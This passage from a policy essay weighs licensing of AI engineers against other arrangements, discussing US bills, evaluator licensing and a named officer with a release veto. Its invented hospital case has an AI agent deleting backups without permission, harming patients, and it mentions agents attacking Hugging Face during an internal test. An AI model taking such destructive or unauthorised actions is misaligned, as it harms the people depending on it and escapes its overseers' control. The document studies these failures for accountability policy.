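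Recent bills in Congress have mostly not addressed AI engineers' qualifications. Those that mention professional licences tend to concern other occupations. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a 2025 bill that would keep doctors, lawyers and engineers subject to malpractice law when they use AI, while protecting developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. Another bill, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would stop companies from offering chatbots that imply they hold a professional licence. Mittelstadt had already called it an oddity that governments license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. The 2025 bill would widen that gap, since a doctor would remain liable for a mistake that began with the developer.

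The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license organisations that assess AI developers, rather than engineers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also puts its duties on the providers of AI systems. Canada licenses software engineers, but this has little effect on the many programmers who work without a licence.

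### One release by a team of 500

Suppose that a team of 500 people trains a frontier model and their company releases it. Six months later, a hospital group is using the model as an agent to reorganise its records. The agent runs short of storage and deletes the backups to make room. A disk then fails, the originals are lost, and patients come to harm because doctors can't see their histories. (The case is invented.)

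Under the rule that Sharma draws from the Hyatt Regency collapse, the person who approved the release is responsible for all of it. If that person was the head of model development, a court or a board would know where to start. But the cause might be a training task that rewarded the model for finishing by any means, a gap in the evaluations, the hospital's decision to let the agent delete files, or all of these together. Mittelstadt notes that such problems can rarely be traced to one team member, and that often nobody understands the whole system.

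The company could instead have a licensed lead sign for each part of the work, such as data, training, testing and safeguards. Engineers can divide responsibility for a building this way because they can calculate the forces that pass from one part to another. Nobody can calculate how a change in the training tasks will affect the safeguards, so each lead could sign in good faith for a part that was sound on its own but not in combination with the others.

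The board's standard would probably require the team to test for dangerous behaviour, invite outsiders to attack the model, record the results and fix any serious faults. If the team did this as thoroughly as its rivals do, the head of development would have met the customary standard, and the patients would have no malpractice claim. A jury applying a standard of ordinary care could still ask whether the company should have released a model that deletes backups without permission. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay however careful it had been, though it might still dispute how much of the harm the hospital caused.

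Before signing, the head of development could have checked the records to see whether the evaluations ran on the final version of the model, whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and whether anyone had left a serious alarm unexplained. Testers could also have watched what the model did when it ran out of storage, if somebody had thought of that situation.

Even the right test might have missed the fault. If the model deletes backups in one such job out of a million, a test of 100,000 jobs has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no failure. Over ten million customer jobs, the model would delete backups about ten times.

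An engineer signing off on this model could therefore honestly vouch only for a procedure and its results, whereas an engineer who seals a beam design vouches for the beam's strength. The weaker promise still has some value, because a person who must sign that every alarm has an explanation has a reason to find one. But a hospital that took the signature as a promise of safety would be relying on something nobody had been able to check. The makers of the COVID-19 tools, by contrast, made basic errors that a competent signer could have found. Licensing suits a narrow medical product better than it suits the frontier models that worry people most.

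Harm can also occur before anyone signs. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. Sharma exempts engineers in research labs because they "are not building systems for public consumption". Read literally, that exemption would cover the people who ran the test, and it could also cover a company that used an unreleased model for months to write its own software. The board could define AI engineering more broadly, but the scheme does not require it to. The exemption for open-source work has a similar gap. If Meta publishes a model's parameters for free, its engineers are both contributing to open source and working for a business, yet Sharma uses such a release as an example of what a profession might forbid.

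The FRONTIER Act handles internal use better. Its definition of deployment leaves out access given to outsiders mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but the Act would require a large developer's published safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. A licensing law could go further and require a signature before a model gets tools that reach outside computers, whoever its users are. The risk in July came from what the agents could reach and did not depend on whether they had customers.

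### Who signs when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but a licence could still be meaningful if the signer can supervise and check the work. Engineers have long sealed work that other people drafted. Code is also a smaller part of the job than in conventional software. According to Choi, AI developers exercise most of their judgement when they choose the learning algorithm, its settings and the training data, and after that the model largely configures itself. A licensed engineer could personally approve those choices even if an AI system had written all the code that implemented them.

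Signing for the work becomes harder when AI systems also make the choices. If agents select the data, design the tests and report the results, the engineer may be signing a summary written by another copy of the same model. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had this problem on a small scale when they used one of the models involved to read the transcripts and were slow to notice its mistakes. A professional standard could limit how much unreviewed AI work one person may sign for.

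Automation also weakens the argument that licensing would help engineers refuse their employers. Sharma compares licensing to the ways workers organise, which give them power because employers need their labour. A company that needs 20 engineers where it once needed 500 has fewer people who might object, and AI agents can do much of an objector's work. An AI system also has no career to lose. The remaining engineers would keep their power to refuse only if the law required a human signature.

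### What else the law could license

Several other arrangements could do part of the work of an engineer's licence. Each deals with a different defect.

| Arrangement | Defect it repairs | Main defect it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for each engineer | Untrained developers, and the ease of replacing one who objects | No standard that separates a safe model from a dangerous one |
| Licence for a company or model | No outside authority can refuse a release | The authority has no such standard either |
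| Voluntary certificate | Buyers can't tell which developers have training | Companies can ignore it |
| Licensed evaluators | Developers judge their own work | Evaluations may miss the danger |
| Named officer with a veto | Nobody in particular is responsible | The company can dismiss the officer |
| Strict liability | Victims have to prove carelessness | The worst harms exceed what a company can pay |

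Sharma objects to licensing companies or models because it would strengthen the largest firms. Engineers would have to work for a licence holder, whereas they could take a personal licence to a new company. This objection is fair for most AI products, such as medical software from a small start-up, but weaker for frontier models, which already cost too much for nearly anyone but the largest firms to train. The assessments in the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that, over three years, had taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An engineer who left such a company with a personal licence would still need the money to train a frontier model.

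The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025 comes closest to licensing models. Developers would pay at least $1 million for each day they released a model without taking part in federal testing, and officials would use the test results to help design licensing procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testing before writing the licence is the right order, since the results might show what a licence could sensibly require.

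Voluntary certificates are the easiest to start. Warden thinks that gatekeeping won't work in a field with around two million American software engineers, many of them self-taught, and suggests that the profession offer its own accreditation as a mark of excellence. Hadley found that two existing certificates in ethical AI were short and that few people had taken them. Large buyers could give more people a reason to get certified. Warden wants governments and other big customers to demand better standards from their suppliers, and Hadley suggests that agencies could require a certificate from anyone who deploys a particular kind of AI. Either would reward training, but a certificate wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

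Licensed evaluators would be more independent. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a testing plan that included its staff's technical qualifications. It would lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, a sensible rule that few personal licences have. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate remedy. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict, but also a reason to report every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to identify.

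Before granting a licence, a government official would have to find that the evaluator's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk, which the bill defines as risk outweighed by the model's expected benefits. That finding requires a probability of catastrophe, which no one can calculate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The official could either refuse every applicant or approve plans on weaker grounds than the law requires.

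Anthropic's draft bill would require less. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would still want developers to hire them again, as Turkey's private building inspectors did. Lawsuits might not correct this incentive, because legislators may protect evaluators from them. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a June 2026 draft of the federal framework gave licensed evaluators a liability shield. Malpractice suits are central to Sharma's scheme, by contrast.

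When nobody on a team of 500 is responsible, the simplest remedy is to name one person who is. Warden wants every software project to have one owner, usually the technical lead, with the power to veto decisions that affect safety. Apple already assigns each task to a "Directly Responsible Individual". Warden admits that executives could still dismiss the owner. Even so, a written objection that cites a recognised code of ethics would help anyone who later sued the company.

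A legislature could strengthen this by borrowing from the steamboat act of 1852, which let a captain overrule the engineer's warning but made the captain and the owners liable for all resulting injuries to passengers. An AI law could require a named officer to approve each release and each risky internal use, and make the company strictly liable if an executive overruled the officer's written objection. The executive in Warden's example would then face a consequence for ignoring the engineers. The officer would not need to prove that the model was dangerous, or pass an exam that nobody yet knows how to write. The rule would not address dangers the officer missed.
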